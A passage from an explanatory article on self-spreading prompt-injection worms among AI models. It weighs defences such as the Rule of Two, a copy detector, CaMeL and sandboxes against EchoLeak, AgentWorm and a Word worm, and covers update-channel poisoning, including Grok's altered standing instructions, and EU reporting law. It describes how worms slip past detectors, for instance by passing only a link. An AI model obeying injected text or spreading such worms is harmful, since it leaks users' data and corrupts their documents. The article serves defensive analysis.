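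Agents that follow the Rule of Two can still spread worms, although a diagram in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost of Meta's text, labels every combination of two properties "safe". For example, an agent with no private data that reads strangers' messages and posts in a group chat follows the rule, but it can pass an attack on to agents that have access to private data. The rule also applies only within a single session, which leaves another gap unless the harness treats memories from earlier sessions as untrustworthy input.

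### Looking for copies

A worm has to reproduce its text, and software can look for this copying without deciding whether the text is an instruction. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes a detector that compares a model's input with its output and raises an alarm when they are too similar. In the paper's tests, it caught every copy of the worm Morris II and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless cases. It also worked on a second collection of emails and on attacks with unfamiliar wording.

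A detector that doesn't judge meaning could need much less computing power than one that does. According to iTnews, Måløy thinks a detector would need to be roughly as capable as the model it protects to recognise an attack like his.

Even a detector that wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless emails will raise mostly false alarms when worms are rare. If assistants write a million emails a day and ten contain a worm, the detector finds all ten but also flags about 15,000 harmless ones. In a large outbreak, if a tenth of the emails contained the worm, it would find 100,000 copies and raise only 13,500 false alarms. A vendor that sees all the alarms could do better, because false alarms come from many different texts, while copies of a worm are much alike.

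The method prevents some ordinary copying, such as quoting a message in a reply or reusing a paragraph from last quarter's report. It would also be less effective against a worm that passes on only a link or the name of a skill, as AgentWorm can.

Nobody has tested all these designs on the same attacks. Apart from the sandbox's result against AgentWorm, the following entries are inferences from how each design works:

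| Design | EchoLeak | AgentWorm | Word worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that discards file changes | No effect, because the attack changed no files | Stopped in tests | Little use, because the user wants to keep the new document |
| Zha and Wang's rules | Stopped, if loading an image counts as a risky action | Stopped, because the agent can't change its rules | The new document gets a warning label but may contain false figures |
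| CaMeL | Stopped, if the policy covers image addresses | Stopped, because a message can't add steps to the plan | False figures and copied text can pass through as data |
| Rule of Two | Needs approval, if loading an image counts as communication | Needs approval only if the agent has sensitive access | Needs approval, which a user who can't see the hidden text may give |
| Copy detector | No effect, because nothing is copied | Catches full copies, may miss links | Probably catches the copied text, but not the false figures |

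The Word worm is the hardest of the three to contain because its harm lies in the document the user asked for. Limits on tools and destinations do little to stop it, since the assistant is authorised to write that document.

### Central control works in both directions

A vendor that can protect all its users with one change can also contain a flaw before it has a repair, by filtering a known attack text, disconnecting an outside service or switching off a feature. If a worm were spreading through email, the vendor could stop its assistants from sending mail for a day. Their R0 would be zero during that time, however persuasive the worm's text was. OpenClaw's maintainers can remove a skill from ClawHub, but they can't switch off a private installation.

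An intruder who controlled the vendor's update channel would have the same reach as the vendor. The poisoned version of Amazon Q went out through Amazon's own release process. With a hosted assistant, the intruder might need to change only the vendor's standing instructions, not the code.

A small-scale case occurred in May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions from users on X. xAI said that somebody had changed Grok's standing instructions without authorisation. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange. An added sentence that made an assistant slightly prefer a certain product would be much harder to notice.

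Vendors can reduce this danger by sending each change to a few users first. If Microsoft sent an update to 1% of Copilot's 30 million paid seats and waited a day, a poisoned update caught that day would reach 300,000 seats instead of 30 million. But the delay would also leave 29.7 million seats without an urgent fix for a day, and it wouldn't expose a backdoor that stayed idle for longer, as the SolarWinds backdoor did for up to two weeks.

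An emergency route that skips the delay would be an intruder's obvious target. A vendor could limit the damage by allowing that route only to block text and disable features, never to add abilities or turn off protections. An intruder who took it over could still cause a mass outage, but couldn't use it to read users' email.

### What the law requires

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are exploiting. A manufacturer must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the manufacturer must also inform affected users. Most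 of the Act's other duties, including the duty to repair vulnerabilities without delay, start in December 2027.

The Act covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, which probably includes the servers behind Copilot in Word. An assistant that people use only through a website may instead fall under separate EU rules for online services. Free software that nobody sells is largely exempt, and organisations that support such projects have lighter duties.

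The Act doesn't mention prompt injection, but it defines a vulnerability broadly, as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit. A model's tendency to follow instructions in strangers' text seems to fit. One of the Act's recitals also lists adversarial attacks among the vulnerabilities specific to AI. Microsoft has listed several Copilot prompt injections in the public catalogue of software flaws.

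The reporting duty starts only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability, so Måløy's demonstration would not have triggered it. Because data theft through an assistant is hard to notice, a vendor may have nothing to report even if thefts occur.

The rule that products must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on sale also starts in December 2027, but it is harder to apply. Taken literally, it could keep every assistant that reads outside text off the European market. Regulators will more likely check whether a vendor has blocked the specific attacks it knows about and limited what a misled model can do.

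The reporting system creates another central target. While the EU was negotiating the Act in 2023, dozens of security experts warned in an open letter that its reports would give government agencies a running list of unpatched flaws, which intruders could steal or the agencies could use for spying.
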